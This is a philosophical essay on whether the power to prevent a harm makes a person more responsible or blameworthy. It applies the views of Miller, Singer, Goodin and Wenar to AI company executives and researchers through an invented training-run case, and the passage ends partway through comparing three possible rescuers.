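# Power to prevent harm as a ground of responsibility, and the blame of AI executives and senior researchers

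## Kinds of responsibility, power and causal share

Moral philosophers disagree about whether the power to prevent a harm makes a person responsible for it. Suppose an artificial intelligence company builds a system that does serious harm. The chief executive could have stopped the work but did not, while a researcher who contributed just as much to the system could not have stopped the work. Is the chief executive more to blame than the researcher?

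Many people would say yes without much thought. The saying that great power brings great responsibility is older than the Spider-Man comics that made it famous. In 1906, Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that Britain's responsibility towards the native people of South Africa was "directly proportionate to our power". But Churchill was talking about what Britain ought to do next, while the question about the chief executive is what she deserves for something that has already happened. A person can accept Churchill's principle without thinking that it answers that question.

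The comparison also depends on what "contributed just as much" means. A person's causal share of a harm is the part of it attributed to her contribution, on some stated measure. Two people with equal shares on one measure may have unequal shares on another. If blame depended only on causal share, the chief executive and the researcher would deserve equal blame. Anyone who thinks the chief executive deserves more must hold that her power adds something her contribution does not already include.

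### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose a man is drowning beside a pier and a strong swimmer is standing on it. What she is responsible for, and in what sense, depends on how he got into the water.

Suppose first that she fainted, fell against him and knocked him over the edge. She is causally responsible for his fall, as a gust of wind might have been. The political theorist Alexa Zellentin distinguishes this case from those in which a person's agency brought about the result, meaning that she acted and her body didn't merely move. Zellentin argues in *Outcome Responsibility* (2018) that causing damage gives no reason to make a person repair it if she didn't cause it through her agency.

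Now suppose that she was carrying a surfboard with ordinary care when a sudden gust swung it round and knocked him in. Nobody should blame her, but this time the accident resulted from something she was doing. She has outcome responsibility, a term that the legal philosopher Tony Honoré coined and the political philosopher David Miller developed. The result is credited or debited to her, without any implication of fault. In an example that Zellentin adapts from Miller, a man lights a bonfire with the usual precautions and sets fire to his neighbour's shed. He apologises and pays, and the neighbour has no reason to think badly of him. In a harder example from Miller, an unusually clumsy person walks into a shop full of cut glass and breaks something. She could not help how her elbow moved, but she knew that she was clumsy and could have stayed outside, so Miller still holds her outcome responsible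 for the breakage.

If the swimmer pushed the man in as a joke, knowing that he could not swim, she is morally responsible for his fall and blameworthy, meaning that she deserves blame for a past act or omission. Blameworthiness comes in degrees. She would be more blameworthy if she had meant to kill him, even if he fell in the same way.

Finally, suppose she was only walking past and had no part in his fall. Most people would say that she ought to go in after him. If so, she has a remedial responsibility, a special duty to put a bad situation right whether or not she caused it. In *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, Brooks quotes Miller, who starts from the idea that leaving the person to suffer would be morally unacceptable. That idea doesn't settle who should act when the pier is crowded. In *The Capacity to Aid*, the philosophy blogger Ballivian (2019) finds it intuitive that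 the best and strongest swimmer on a beach has the greatest responsibility to save a drowning child. On this view, her responsibility is greatest because of her capacity, meaning her ability to prevent or repair the harm.

Even in a rescue, the duty to help does not always fall on the most capable person. In *Distributing States' Duties*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins (2016) imagines a team of mountaineers with an injured member who needs help down the mountain. If the injury is serious, she would perhaps send the strongest climber, in case the injured man needs carrying. If it is slight, his closest friend in the team may be the better choice, and if a teammate caused the injury, that teammate may owe him the help.

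One person can be responsible in several of these senses at once. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated this with a story, retold in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, about a drunken sea captain who lost his ship. The captain always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for negligence, a civil court held him responsible for the loss of life and property, and Hart added that he was morally responsible for many deaths. Hart's list of senses also includes role responsibility, meaning the duties that come with a position such as captain, and "capacity responsibility", meaning the general ability to reason and control one's conduct. The second term can mislead here, because most adults have that general ability, while the capacity to rescue someone is narrower and much less evenly spread.

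### Before and after the event

While the man is still in the water, the swimmer's responsibility is forward-looking, meaning that it concerns what she should do from now on. Once he has drowned, people may ask her why she stood there, and they are then asking about backward-looking responsibility. In everyday speech, people often don't distinguish the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who says that the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine. The speaker is asserting an obligation without blaming anyone. A journalist who writes of the "moral responsibility" of AI executives might mean that they have a duty to act, or that they have already done wrong.

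In *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, the legal philosopher R.A. Duff connects responsibility before an event with responsibility after it. English law makes parents responsible for their children's attendance at school. Duff writes that we hold a mother responsible for her child's truancy afterwards only insofar as it was her responsibility beforehand to see that the child attended. A passer-by who noticed the child in the park that morning isn't answerable for the truancy unless they also had a duty to act.

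If being able to prevent a harm gives a person a duty to prevent it, then her power establishes the earlier duty that blaming her requires, though she may still not be blameworthy. Duff distinguishes being responsible for something, in the sense of having to answer for it, from being blameworthy for it, and a person may accept that she must answer and then give a good answer. The swimmer might have been pulling someone else out at the time. A chief executive might say that she kept a project going because she believed cancelling it would make matters worse. Whether that is a good answer depends on what she knew and how carefully she had looked into it.

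A few philosophers have connected power to blame much more directly. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is to ask where reward and punishment will be effective, and J.J.C. Smart defended a similar view in 1961. Such a view gives an obvious reason to blame chief executives, since a change in their behaviour changes so much else. R. Jay Wallace objected that this leaves out the attitude central to blame, which is directed at a particular person for a particular wrong. Critics have also objected that blaming an innocent person can sometimes have excellent effects. The objection seems right for the present question, because the usefulness of blaming chief executives is a reason to do it but does not show that they deserve it.

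### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have had enough control over what she did, and she must have known enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the second condition with the case of John, who presses a button on a gym wall. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. We would ordinarily blame him only if he was aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, and the chance that someone would get hurt. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he had an alternative.

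Most philosophers think ignorance does not excuse a person who is to blame for it. John, for example, may have thrown away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a sign above the button. In that case, his blame for the injury is what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls derivative, meaning that it traces back to an earlier moment when he did meet the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers disagree about how much he had to have in mind at that moment. On the strictest view, all blame traces back to an act that the person consciously believed was wrong while doing it. Such acts may be rare, and blame would then be rare too. Opponents reply that people could then avoid blame by taking care not to think about what they were doing. This objection has force in a large company, where an executive can often arrange not to see a worrying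 test result.

The control condition bears more directly on power. For Duff, something is within my power if I can bring it about when I see reason to. A rough test for telling "could not" from "would not" is whether the person would do it if offered what she regarded as a good enough incentive. By this test, a chief executive who says she could not have cancelled a project could in fact have done so if she would have cancelled it to save her own job.

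Some theorists of criminal law define control more strictly, so that a person controls an outcome only if it depends on nothing outside their control. Nobody in an AI company, including the chief executive, controls a harm in that sense, because the outcome always depends on other people and partly on luck. People could then be judged only for their choices and attempts. Duff rejects this strict definition and holds people responsible for the actual results of their reckless or negligent conduct, which is also how most people talk about a driver who kills someone.

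Blame may not even require the ability to do otherwise. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described a man, Jones, who decides to do something and does it. Unknown to Jones, a second man, Black, would have made him do it if he had wavered. Jones could not have avoided the act, but he seems responsible for it because he did it for his own reasons and Black never interfered. Critics answer that the example either assumes determinism or leaves Jones some alternative. The researcher in the opening question can be open to blame even if Frankfurt's argument fails, because she could have refused to do her own part. Her inability to stop the project is a defence against the charge of failing to stop it, but not against the charge of helping with it.

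### Authority, influence and physical ability

People at a company can have different kinds of power, and someone can have one kind without the others. Formal authority is the right to decide that comes with a position, such as a chief executive's right under company rules to cancel a project. Influence is the ability to change what colleagues do by persuasion or example. A respected scientist may have a great deal of influence without any right to give orders. Physical ability is the ability to carry out an action oneself. An engineer with the right passwords might be able to shut down a computing cluster, although nobody has authorised her to.

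Each kind of power has its own weakness. A chief executive's order achieves little if the staff ignore it or the board reverses it. Influence works only through other people's choices, so a person may not know how much she has until she tries to use it, which makes the knowledge condition harder to meet. The engineer can be quite sure of success, but she would have to break the rules and would probably lose her job. Ballivian reports Miller's complaint that talk of capacity confuses how effective a person would be with how great a burden acting would place on her. The chief executive and the engineer could be equally effective at stopping the same work, but the burden on each would be very different.

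### Halting work and preventing harm

All of this concerns stopping a piece of work. Stopping the work may not prevent the harm, and much of the argument about AI executives depends on whether it does.

Power to halt is the ability to stop a piece of work in one's own organisation, while power to prevent is the ability to make a harm less likely overall. A person can have full power to halt and almost no power to prevent. Suppose two kiosks on a beach hire out the same leaky boats, and the owner of one could close it this afternoon. If her customers would then hire boats from the other kiosk, a drowning would be about as likely as before. Her power to prevent would be greater if the other kiosk had few boats to spare, or if her closing made its owner reconsider.

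The head of an AI company may be in the same position. She can cancel a project, but a rival may finish a very similar one a few months later. A researcher with no power to halt any project may still have some power to prevent harm, for example by finding a dangerous flaw and telling every company about it. When people say an executive "could have stopped it", they may mean the work or the harm. It is usually easier to establish that she could have stopped the work, since that depends mostly on who had authority inside one firm. Whether she could have stopped the harm depends on what other firms and governments would have done, and she may have had no good way of knowing that.

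### An invented company

An invented case illustrates these distinctions. An AI company plans a training run, the long computation in which an AI model learns from data. The run goes ahead only if the chief executive approves it and at least seven of the company's ten researchers work on it. She approves it, and all ten work on it. The finished system later does serious harm.

One of the ten is the head of research. She has no authority to cancel the run, but three of the others would follow her if she refused to work on it. Nobody would follow any of the remaining nine. Suppose also that the chief executive and all ten researchers had read the same warnings beforehand, so differences in knowledge do not explain any difference in blame. The chief executive has formal authority, the head of research has her influence and her own labour to withhold, and the others have only their labour to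 withhold. The example leaves open whether a rival was training a similar system and what power any of them had to prevent the harm.

Philosophers take four main positions on how a person's power affects her responsibility in cases like this. David Miller treats capacity as one of several connections that can tie a person to a bad situation, along with others such as having caused it or benefited from it. On a more demanding view, a person who can prevent something bad without too great a sacrifice has a duty to do so for that reason alone. Iris Marion Young, who wrote about injustices that many people produce together while following accepted rules, thought that everyone who takes part shares a duty to change those rules, and that how much each person should do depends partly on how much power they have. Others deny that ability alone creates any responsibility and require a further link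 between the person and the harm, such as a role she accepted or a wrong she did.

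## David Miller's view: capacity as one connection among several

In many of the worst situations, people are suffering and others could relieve the suffering, but nobody in particular is responsible for doing so. In *Distributing responsibilities*, Miller (2001) asked who should be given that responsibility. A remedial responsibility, in his sense, falls on some agents more than on others. A duty that everyone shares equally is too easy to neglect. Miller argued in *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008) that if we say only that humanity must prevent dangerous climate change, each person can excuse himself by passing the responsibility to someone else.

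The 2001 article examined several principles that might each determine, on their own, who should relieve suffering. The responsibility could fall on whoever caused the suffering, whoever was to blame for it, whoever was best able to relieve it, or people from the sufferers' community. Miller thought that each principle fits some cases and gives the wrong answer in others. He therefore came to treat them as connections, meaning ways in which a person or nation can be linked to a bad situation, rather than as rivals. In his book *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he listed six connections: causal responsibility, moral responsibility, outcome responsibility, capacity, community and benefit.

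Imagine that solvent from a workshop's tank has leaked into a village's only well. The workshop's owner knew the tank was rusting and did nothing. He has three of the connections, since he helped to cause the leak, it resulted from the way he ran his business, and he was at fault. The village shopkeeper had no part in the leak but benefits from it, because she is selling far more bottled water than usual. Villagers who still have some rainwater belong to the same community as those who have none. A farmer in the next valley has never met the villagers, but he has the capacity to help because he owns a water tanker.

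These connections matter only because the villagers need water. *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice* (Dzah, 2017), a master's thesis on Miller's theory, quotes Miller as saying that the "weight of justification" rests on the pressing need for relief and on the necessity of picking out someone in particular to provide it. A shopkeeper who wins customers from the shop across the street is outcome responsible for her rival's losses, but she owes him nothing, because nobody has to put right a loss of customers in fair competition. Where the need is pressing, a slight connection can be enough. The tanker is the farmer's only link to the village, but if nobody else can bring water, he ought to.

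### The capacity principle

Capacity is the connection that bears most directly on people with power. Under the capacity principle, agents have remedial responsibility according to their capacity to discharge it. Ballivian interprets this to mean that the greater a person's capacity, the stronger her obligation.

The principle has a practical attraction. When many people contribute to a harm through something as complicated as the world economy, it is nearly impossible to work out how much each contributed or gained. Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, calls this the disentanglement problem and suggests that finding out what each person can do to help may be much easier.

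Miller's first complaint is that the principle mixes how effectively someone can help with how much helping would burden them. The strongest swimmer on a beach may be afraid of the water, so that she would carry out the rescue well but suffer badly, or she may hate the attention that rescuers get. If she is only slightly stronger than the next swimmer and the burden on her is much greater, Miller doubts that she is obviously the right person to send. The principle gives no answer in such a case until someone weighs effectiveness against burden.

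Ballivian replies that capacity consists of ability and opportunity, and does not include the burden of acting. Fear reduces a swimmer's capacity if it might make her freeze halfway, but not if it only makes the rescue unpleasant. Ballivian imagines two people on a beach who are equally likely to save a drowning child, but one is less fit and would be sore the next morning. In another version, one is wearing a swimsuit and the other is wearing work clothes that the sea would ruin. Ballivian's intuition is that in both versions the two people have the same capacity and equally strong obligations.

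The intuition is plausible, but both burdens are tiny compared with a child's life. If one of the swimmers had a heart condition and a one in ten chance of dying from the effort, most people would send the other, even if both were certain to reach the child. Ballivian can accept this, having allowed that the burden on the rescuer may matter in some other way. The disagreement with Miller is then mostly about where to count that burden.

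Whether cost counts as part of capacity affects how we describe people who fail to act. Suppose an engineer could shut down a computing cluster but would lose her job for it. If cost is part of capacity, she is less able to stop the work than a chief executive who could cancel it at little personal cost. If cost is separate, the two are equally able and the engineer has a better excuse. The second description seems clearer, because under it people can't say they were unable to act when they mean that acting would have required too great a sacrifice.

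Dzah, by contrast, defines capacity by cost alone. A state has the capacity to repair a harm if doing so would not push it below some minimum, such as being able to meet its own people's basic needs. Dzah leaves out effectiveness, arguing that we can judge it only afterwards. That seems wrong. We often know beforehand who swims better, and a rich state with no relevant expertise may be able to afford a rescue that it can't carry out.

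Collins more usefully suggests that the burden of helping may weaken some connections more than others. Suppose a mountaineer has injured her brother through her own fault and is also the strongest climber in the team. If helping him down the mountain would be a heavy burden for her, her strength might count for much less as a reason why she must do it, while her fault would count for only slightly less. If Collins is right, a person whose only connection to a harm is the power to repair it can decline because of a smaller burden than a person who is to blame for it can.

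Miller's other complaint is that the capacity principle ignores how people came to be able or unable to help. The farmer may own a tanker because he saved for ten years while his neighbour, who earned just as much, spent the money on holidays. Under the principle, the farmer would still have to carry the water in every drought, and the neighbour would owe nothing. People can also get rid of a capacity. If the workshop's owner gave all his money to his son on the morning after the leak, he could no longer pay for repairs, so under the principle he would no longer have a duty to. A chief executive who signed away her right to cancel a project just before it became dangerous would be in a similar position.

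A defender of the capacity principle can answer that none of this history helps people who are thirsty now. That is a good reason to ignore the history when deciding who should drive the tanker this afternoon, but a poor reason to ignore it when deciding who should pay for the diesel. Miller can use other connections to decide who should pay.

### When the connections conflict

Brooks quotes Miller's remark that "there is no algorithm" for settling conflicts among the six connections and that we have to rely on our intuitions about how important each one is. A fixed ranking would be simpler but would go wrong in ordinary cases. Whether we ranked strength above friendship or below it, we would sometimes send the wrong person down with the injured mountaineer.

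A connection can also be stronger or weaker, as Collins shows with the injured man's sister. She may have caused his fall, but only because the rocks were slippery and his shoes were worn; they may not have spoken for years; and she may be the strongest climber by only a little. Each of these connections might be too weak to give her the duty on its own, but together they could be enough. None of Miller's six connections has priority in every case. Dzah describes them as weighing equally, which is less accurate because equal weights would be just as rigid as a ranking.

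In the village, different people are connected to the problem in different ways. The workshop's owner has the strongest connections through fault and cause, but he is bankrupt and has no vehicle. The farmer has a full tanker and a free afternoon, though he had nothing to do with the leak. The villagers need water today, and blaming the owner will not provide it, so the farmer should bring it unless doing so would be a very heavy burden on him.

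The well also needs replacing, at a cost of, say, £20,000, which is a separate job. Collins describes five teenage friends who do odd jobs for pocket money. While they are moving a bookcase, one of them, Tim, chats instead of watching his feet and stumbles on the stairs, and the bookcase slides down and breaks a passing child's foot. For the next minute, everyone should lift as hard as they can. If the others were careful, and fault is the only reason the group owes the child anything, Tim should pay the whole medical bill. Capacity and fault conflict less than they first seem to, because we can assign the lifting by capacity and the bill by fault.

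By the same reasoning, the owner should pay for the new well and the farmer's diesel. But he can manage only £2,000, in instalments from his wages. The hard question is who should pay the other £18,000. The farmer could afford it, the shopkeeper has made money out of the leak, and the villagers will use the well. Miller would have us compare these connections and judge, but he does not say what the answer is.

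### Brooks's objections

Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objected that a state could be causally and morally responsible for suffering elsewhere and still have no duty to relieve it. He added that no international body could make states with remedial duties fulfil them or hold the culprits to account. The village has the same problem, since the owner's carelessness costs the owner nothing if the farmer pays for everything. Collins notes that the teenagers likewise have less reason to watch their footing if their friends will share the bill.

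Miller has a partial reply. A person who escapes the duty to repair a harm is still to blame for it, and someone who repairs it in his place may have a claim against him. Miller also counts fault as a connection, so a culprit who is able to help will often be the first person with a duty to do so.

Miller argued in his 2008 lectures that states do not need a world government to make them cooperate on climate change. He expected them mostly to keep to an agreement they thought fair if they could see others keeping to it. Complying states could make trade agreements conditional on others meeting their targets. He also asked whether complying states would have to do more themselves when others defaulted. This approach seems reasonable for states that have signed an agreement and want to keep trading, but it gives much less protection against a culprit who never agreed to anything.

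In *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities*, Brooks (2011) later argued that Miller's procedure was also flawed and proposed a version with two stages. Dzah quotes Brooks's central point that it makes no sense to weigh a nation's other connections if it lacks the capacity to help. In Brooks's version, we should first set aside those who cannot help, and then use the other connections to choose among those who can.

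This is sensible, since a duty that nobody can carry out does the victims no good. But it makes Brooks's earlier complaint harder to answer, because a bankrupt culprit is now ruled out before anyone considers his fault. Dzah, who adopts the two stages, tries to avoid this by letting us identify the workshop's owner as the person who ought to have repaired the damage and still assign the work to somebody else. Dzah applies this to a state that wronged another long ago and is now too poor to make amends. Several richer states could take over the task as a group, although none of them took part in the wrong.

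The result of the first stage depends on how we describe the task. The workshop's owner cannot pay for a new well, but he can dig, apologise and hand over part of his wages. The result also depends on whether we test people singly or together. Dzah retells an example from the philosopher Virginia Held, in which one of seven strangers in a subway car starts to strangle another. None of the remaining five could stop him alone, but together they could without serious injury. If we test them one at a time, all five fail and nobody has to help. In the invented AI company, which needs seven of its ten researchers for the training run, an ordinary researcher cannot stop the run by refusing alone, but any four can stop it by refusing together.

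Capacity also has a different role in Brooks's procedure than in the capacity principle. Brooks uses it as a threshold, and people far above the threshold owe no more on that account than people barely above it. The chief executive and the head of research would both meet it, since either can stop the run. To show that the chief executive owes more, one would have to give extra weight to her greater capacity at the second stage, which means relying on Miller's intuitions again.

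### Whether intuition gives enough guidance

Brooks also objects to how Miller weighs the connections. Two people could agree on every fact about the well and still disagree about whether the farmer or the shopkeeper should pay. If they followed Miller, they could only compare intuitions, and intuitions about such things are easily biased. Miller observed that countries in climate negotiations tend to choose the principles of justice that best serve their interests. He also warned philosophers against accepting a principle too readily because it leads to a conclusion they already favour, such as that the West should bear most of the cost. Someone who already dislikes the heads of AI companies will find it easy to give capacity a lot of weight.

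One reply is that more definite principles are possible for particular problems. For climate change, Miller proposed a principle of equal sacrifice. It exempts societies in which poverty is endemic. The others must cut emissions until the total falls to an agreed ceiling, and each must give up the same amount of economic growth per person. This principle is much more precise than a list of six connections, but Miller had to defend it separately, and other problems would need other principles.

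Another reply is that the exact weights often make no difference. Collins accepts that precise numbers will rarely be plausible and that people with different views will have to compromise. But she thinks that in some cases, such as reparations to Black Americans, the same people would have to pay on any reasonable weighting. This is true of many easy cases. When the connections conflict, as they do over the £18,000, Brooks's objection still seems serious to me.

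### Covering what wrongdoers leave unpaid

Collins has a method for dealing with sums like the £18,000, though she writes about states. A state can owe a debt for a wrong that no living citizen took part in. She calls this a shortfall, because the state has a duty but no citizen has done anything to deserve bearing its cost.

Collins starts from the idea that the costs of a group's duty should follow the reasons for the duty. If the teenagers owed the child help because of both fault and capacity, and fault counted twice as much, about 67% of the cost would go to members according to their fault and about 33% according to their capacity. If one of the reasons applies to no member, the others can cover its part. In her simplified example, Australia owes $1 billion in reparations to Aboriginal people. Half of the duty rests on wrongdoing, 30% on the capacity to repair relations and 20% on benefit.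 If no living Australian had done any wrong (which Collins says is false), the other two reasons would keep their ratio of three to two, so capacity would account for $600 million and benefit for $400 million.

Collins adds that capacity and benefit can require Australia to pay the whole billion only if they would have been strong enough to require it without any wrongdoing. If they could require only $500 million, Australia should pay only that. In the village, the farmer's capacity may oblige him to deliver water for a week but not to buy a well, and the owner's bankruptcy does not change that. Collins says that if we are reluctant to accept the smaller sum, we should ask whether capacity or benefit carries more weight than we first thought. That may be honest reflection, but it also lets us adjust the weights until we get the answer we wanted.

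Collins considers two objections. One is that victims never receive what the wrongdoer owed them, since the money comes from people who are merely able to pay or who benefited. She agrees, but thinks it matters most that victims are compensated as fully as possible. Some victims would disagree. A villager might care more about an apology from the workshop's owner than about who paid for the well, and the farmer can't apologise on his behalf.

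The other objection is that assigning duties by capacity may give them to the wrong party. Suppose that Myanmar oppresses its Rohingya minority, and that generations later the oppressors are dead but relations are still bad. Australia might have the most capacity to help the Rohingya, Bangladesh the closest association with them, and China the largest benefit from the injustice. It would be strange if Myanmar's duty passed to the other three. Collins answers that Myanmar has all three connections to some degree, and that together these may outweigh the one stronger connection each of the other countries has. She adds that being rich and influential is not the same as being able to repair a relationship, which outsiders can rarely do unless the parties are willing. So who has the most capacity depends on the task. Australia may have the strongest duty to help the Rohingya in general, while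 Myanmar has the strongest duty to repair its own relations with them.

### Nations, individuals and blame

Miller wrote mostly about nations. In the 2008 lectures he assigned the costs of preventing climate change to states first, because they can coordinate people's behaviour on a large enough scale, and left each state to divide its costs among its citizens. Brooks argues that other communities can have remedial duties too, and gives the Catholic Church and the profession of academic philosophy as examples. He is less sure about companies. People at Google helped to secure the release of Wael Ghonim, a marketing executive there, after he went missing in Egypt in 2011, but Brooks finds it unclear whether ties between colleagues meet the conditions Miller sets for ties between fellow nationals. Williams, in *Ranking Agents of Justice*, considers when commercial corporations should act against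 injustice, and thinks it too simple to choose among possible agents by capacity alone.

Even if a company has a duty, it does not follow that any particular employee has it. Collins imagines that Britain has a duty to provide medical care to climate refugees because it is able to. She argues that the country's doctors should not have to bear the whole burden, because the duty comes from Britain's ability to train and pay doctors rather than from the abilities of particular doctors. Similarly, we can know that an AI company could have cancelled a project without knowing which people inside it could have brought that about.

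Miller's theory also doesn't measure blame. Iwaki distinguishes reparatory reasoning, which begins with who contributed to a harm or gained from it and requires them to make amends in proportion, from remedial reasoning, which begins with a problem that someone has to solve. Miller's reasoning is remedial, so he can assign duties to people who merely happen to be able to help. The farmer's duty to bring water doesn't imply that he did anything wrong. Blame is one of the theory's six connections, but we have to know who is to blame before we can use it. So even if the chief executive has a strong duty under the theory to repair the harm, we can't conclude that she was very much to blame for it.

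The chief executive's case also differs from the village case in that the harm has not happened yet when she decides whether to approve the training run. Remedial responsibility may cover prevention too. *Rethinking Responsibility for Mitigating Climate Change Harm* (2024) proposes it as a basis for duties to limit climate harm, and Miller's lectures were about preventing further warming. If it does, the chief executive's power to prevent the harm could help give her a duty to do so, though that alone would not make her blameworthy.

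## The view that being able to help is enough

On Miller's view, the farmer's tanker is only one of the things that might connect somebody to the thirsty villagers. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the moral philosopher Peter Singer defended a principle under which the tanker and the villagers' need are enough to make the farmer responsible for helping. He was writing about East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. Singer argued that most people in rich countries had acted wrongly by doing very little to help, though they did not think so.

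### Singer's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Suffering and death from a lack of food, shelter or medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving away money that they would otherwise spend on things like new clothes, which are much less important.
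4. So they ought to give the money away, and it is wrong not to.

Most of the controversy is about the second step, though it looks harmless. Singer illustrates it with a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. The man ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with a child's death. He didn't push the child in, he isn't a relative, and he never agreed to be a lifeguard, so being able to save the child easily seems to be enough to give him the duty.

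A sacrifice is of comparable importance if it means causing something equally bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote an equally important good. People who are not utilitarians can therefore accept the principle. Someone who thinks stealing is wrong in itself can accept it without concluding that she should rob a bank to help the refugees.

Singer also gave a weaker version, which requires us to prevent something very bad only if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Suppose a woman could save a stranger's life by giving up her violin lessons. The strong version requires her to give them up, because a life is much more important, but the weak version lets her keep them if they have any moral significance. Singer thought the strong version was correct, and he accepted that it might require us to give until another gift would cause us as much suffering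 as it relieved. He offered the weak version to show that even a modest principle would change how we live. In a later postscript, he concluded that the weak version was too weak, because people could escape the duty too easily. He agreed with the philosopher John Arthur that they could count fashionable clothes as morally significant without being obviously irrational.

Neither version makes an exception for people who are far away, or for cases in which many others could help. The man's duty to save the child is no weaker if other people are standing around the pond doing nothing. An objector might say that £5 from everyone would be enough for the refugees, so nobody owes more than £5. Singer replies that this would follow only if everyone actually gave £5. When others do give, less remains to be done, so each person's duty is smaller.

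Under Singer's principle, the chief executive of the invented AI company would have a duty to refuse to approve the training run if refusing would prevent the harm without sacrificing anything comparable. Her salary isn't comparable to serious harm to many people, though a medical advance that only this system could make might be. How she got her power makes no difference. But the principle doesn't settle which of ten people should wade into a pond to save a child, because each of them ought to do it until one of them does.

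### Goodin on vulnerability

Most people think they owe more to their own children, friends and clients than to strangers. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that these duties come from the other person's vulnerability, whereas a common explanation is that people took them on voluntarily. On his view, someone has a special responsibility to protect other people's interests to the extent that those interests are especially vulnerable to her choices. People can be vulnerable to her neglect as well as to her actions.

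Suppose the only doctor on an island meets a man with a burst appendix. She could demand his house as her fee, and he would probably agree. Most of us would say she already had a duty to treat him and so had no right to demand the house. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, a blog post about the book, quotes Goodin's claim that such responsibilities "precede and constrain any bargain."

In this sense, a person is always vulnerable to somebody. *The Vulnerability Principle*, from the same blog, gives the example of an airline passenger who stops breathing. His life depends on the flight attendants and anyone else who knows how to resuscitate him, but not in the same way on a philosopher who never learned. The post quotes Goodin as saying that the duty falls on you in particular because of "your special ability to help".

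This gives a clearer reason than Singer's principle does to think that duty grows with power. If stopping the training run would make people safer, their safety depends more on the chief executive, who can stop it alone, than on a researcher who would need three colleagues to join her. It also explains why the number of possible helpers can matter. If ten people could save a child, she depends less on each of them than she would on a lone rescuer, but once nine have clearly decided not to help, she depends entirely on the tenth.

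Vulnerability doesn't always create a duty, though. A man may be miserable for years if the woman he loves refuses to marry him. His happiness depends on her choice and nobody else can help him, but she has no duty to marry him. Goodin could answer that the duty to protect people covers only certain interests, or that marrying him would be far too great a sacrifice for her. Either answer seems reasonable, but then her power over his happiness is not enough by itself to give her a duty.

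### Wenar's least-cost principle

When one car runs into the back of another, we usually hold the driver behind responsible, even though the collision had many causes, perhaps including a crying baby and a rabbit on the road. In *Responsibility and Severe Poverty*, Wenar (2007) argues that we do so because the driver behind could most easily have prevented it, since the other car was right in front of her. He proposes that responsibility for averting a threat to someone's basic well-being falls on whoever can avert it most easily, unless doing so would be an excessive burden. He sums up much of this with the saying about power and responsibility.

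Wenar uses the principle to explain why powerboats must keep clear of sailing ships, which are harder to steer. It also explains why adults are responsible for keeping themselves away from cliff edges, since they can do that more easily than anyone else can do it for them. Where a threat is predictable, we assign the responsibility to the role that can usually prevent the harm most easily. Under the traffic rules, the driver behind is always responsible, even when the driver in front could have avoided the collision more easily. The roads would be much more dangerous if drivers had to work out each time who should brake.

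When the person with the first responsibility fails to act, the responsibility "steps back" to the person who can next most easily act. In Wenar's version of the pond, a man on a bench beside the water watches the child drowning. The first responsibility is his, but if he doesn't go in, a passer-by who is further away must. She must go whether the man is callous or disabled, although only the callous man deserves blame.

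Suppose again that stopping the training run would avert the harm. The chief executive is responsible first, because she can stop the run by withholding her signature. If she approves it, the responsibility passes to the head of research, whose refusal would also stop it. If the head of research goes along with it too, four of the others could still stop the run, but they would first have to find and trust one another. At some point the burden of acting becomes excessive, and the responsibility passes no further.

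Wenar's principle resembles an idea in accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi took the law's aim to be reducing the costs of accidents and of avoiding them as far as fairness allows. *Best Cost Avoider*, a video by the Federalist Society, an American legal organisation, attributes to him the idea that the party able to prevent a problem most cheaply should sometimes pay to prevent it. Lawyers call this party the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose sparks from passing trains will burn £5,000 worth of a farmer's wheat. The railway could fit spark guards for £500, or the farmer could leave a strip unplanted at a cost of £2,000, so the railway is the cheapest cost avoider. If the sparks would burn only £300 worth of wheat, letting it burn would be cheaper than either precaution.

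Calabresi asked who should bear the costs of accidents, while Wenar mainly asks who ought to act when someone's life or basic needs are at risk. A legal rule could make the railway pay because the railway can fit guards cheaply, even if it has done nothing blameworthy. So being the cheapest cost avoider doesn't show that someone deserves blame.

Wenar supports his principle by arguing that it explains judgements we already make, but I think some of those judgements have another explanation. He says that we make gunmen responsible for preventing shootings because not shooting is easier than wearing armour all day. But suppose a shop sold a weightless bulletproof shirt for £1, and an angry gunman found it extremely hard to control himself. The people around him could then prevent the harm more easily than he could, but it would still be his responsibility not to shoot. The duty not to harm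 people doesn't seem to depend on who can prevent the harm most easily.

### Three ways to be the best person to help

As Miller pointed out, the most effective helper may not be the one who would bear the smallest burden, and the richest may be a third person. Suppose a boy is stuck on a sandbank as the tide comes in, and three people have boats.

| | Chance of saving the boy | Cost to the rescuer | Savings |
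|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 95% | £4,000 | £20,000 |
| Sam | 90% | £20 | £3,000 |
| Tara | 70% | £1,000 | £5,000,000 |

Ruth's boat is the fastest, but the shallow water would ruin its engine. Sam has a rowing boat and would lose an hour's pay. Tara has a large yacht that is hard to steer. Ruth should go if we choose the most effective rescuer, Sam if we choose the one who would lose the least money, and Tara if we choose the one with the most resources.

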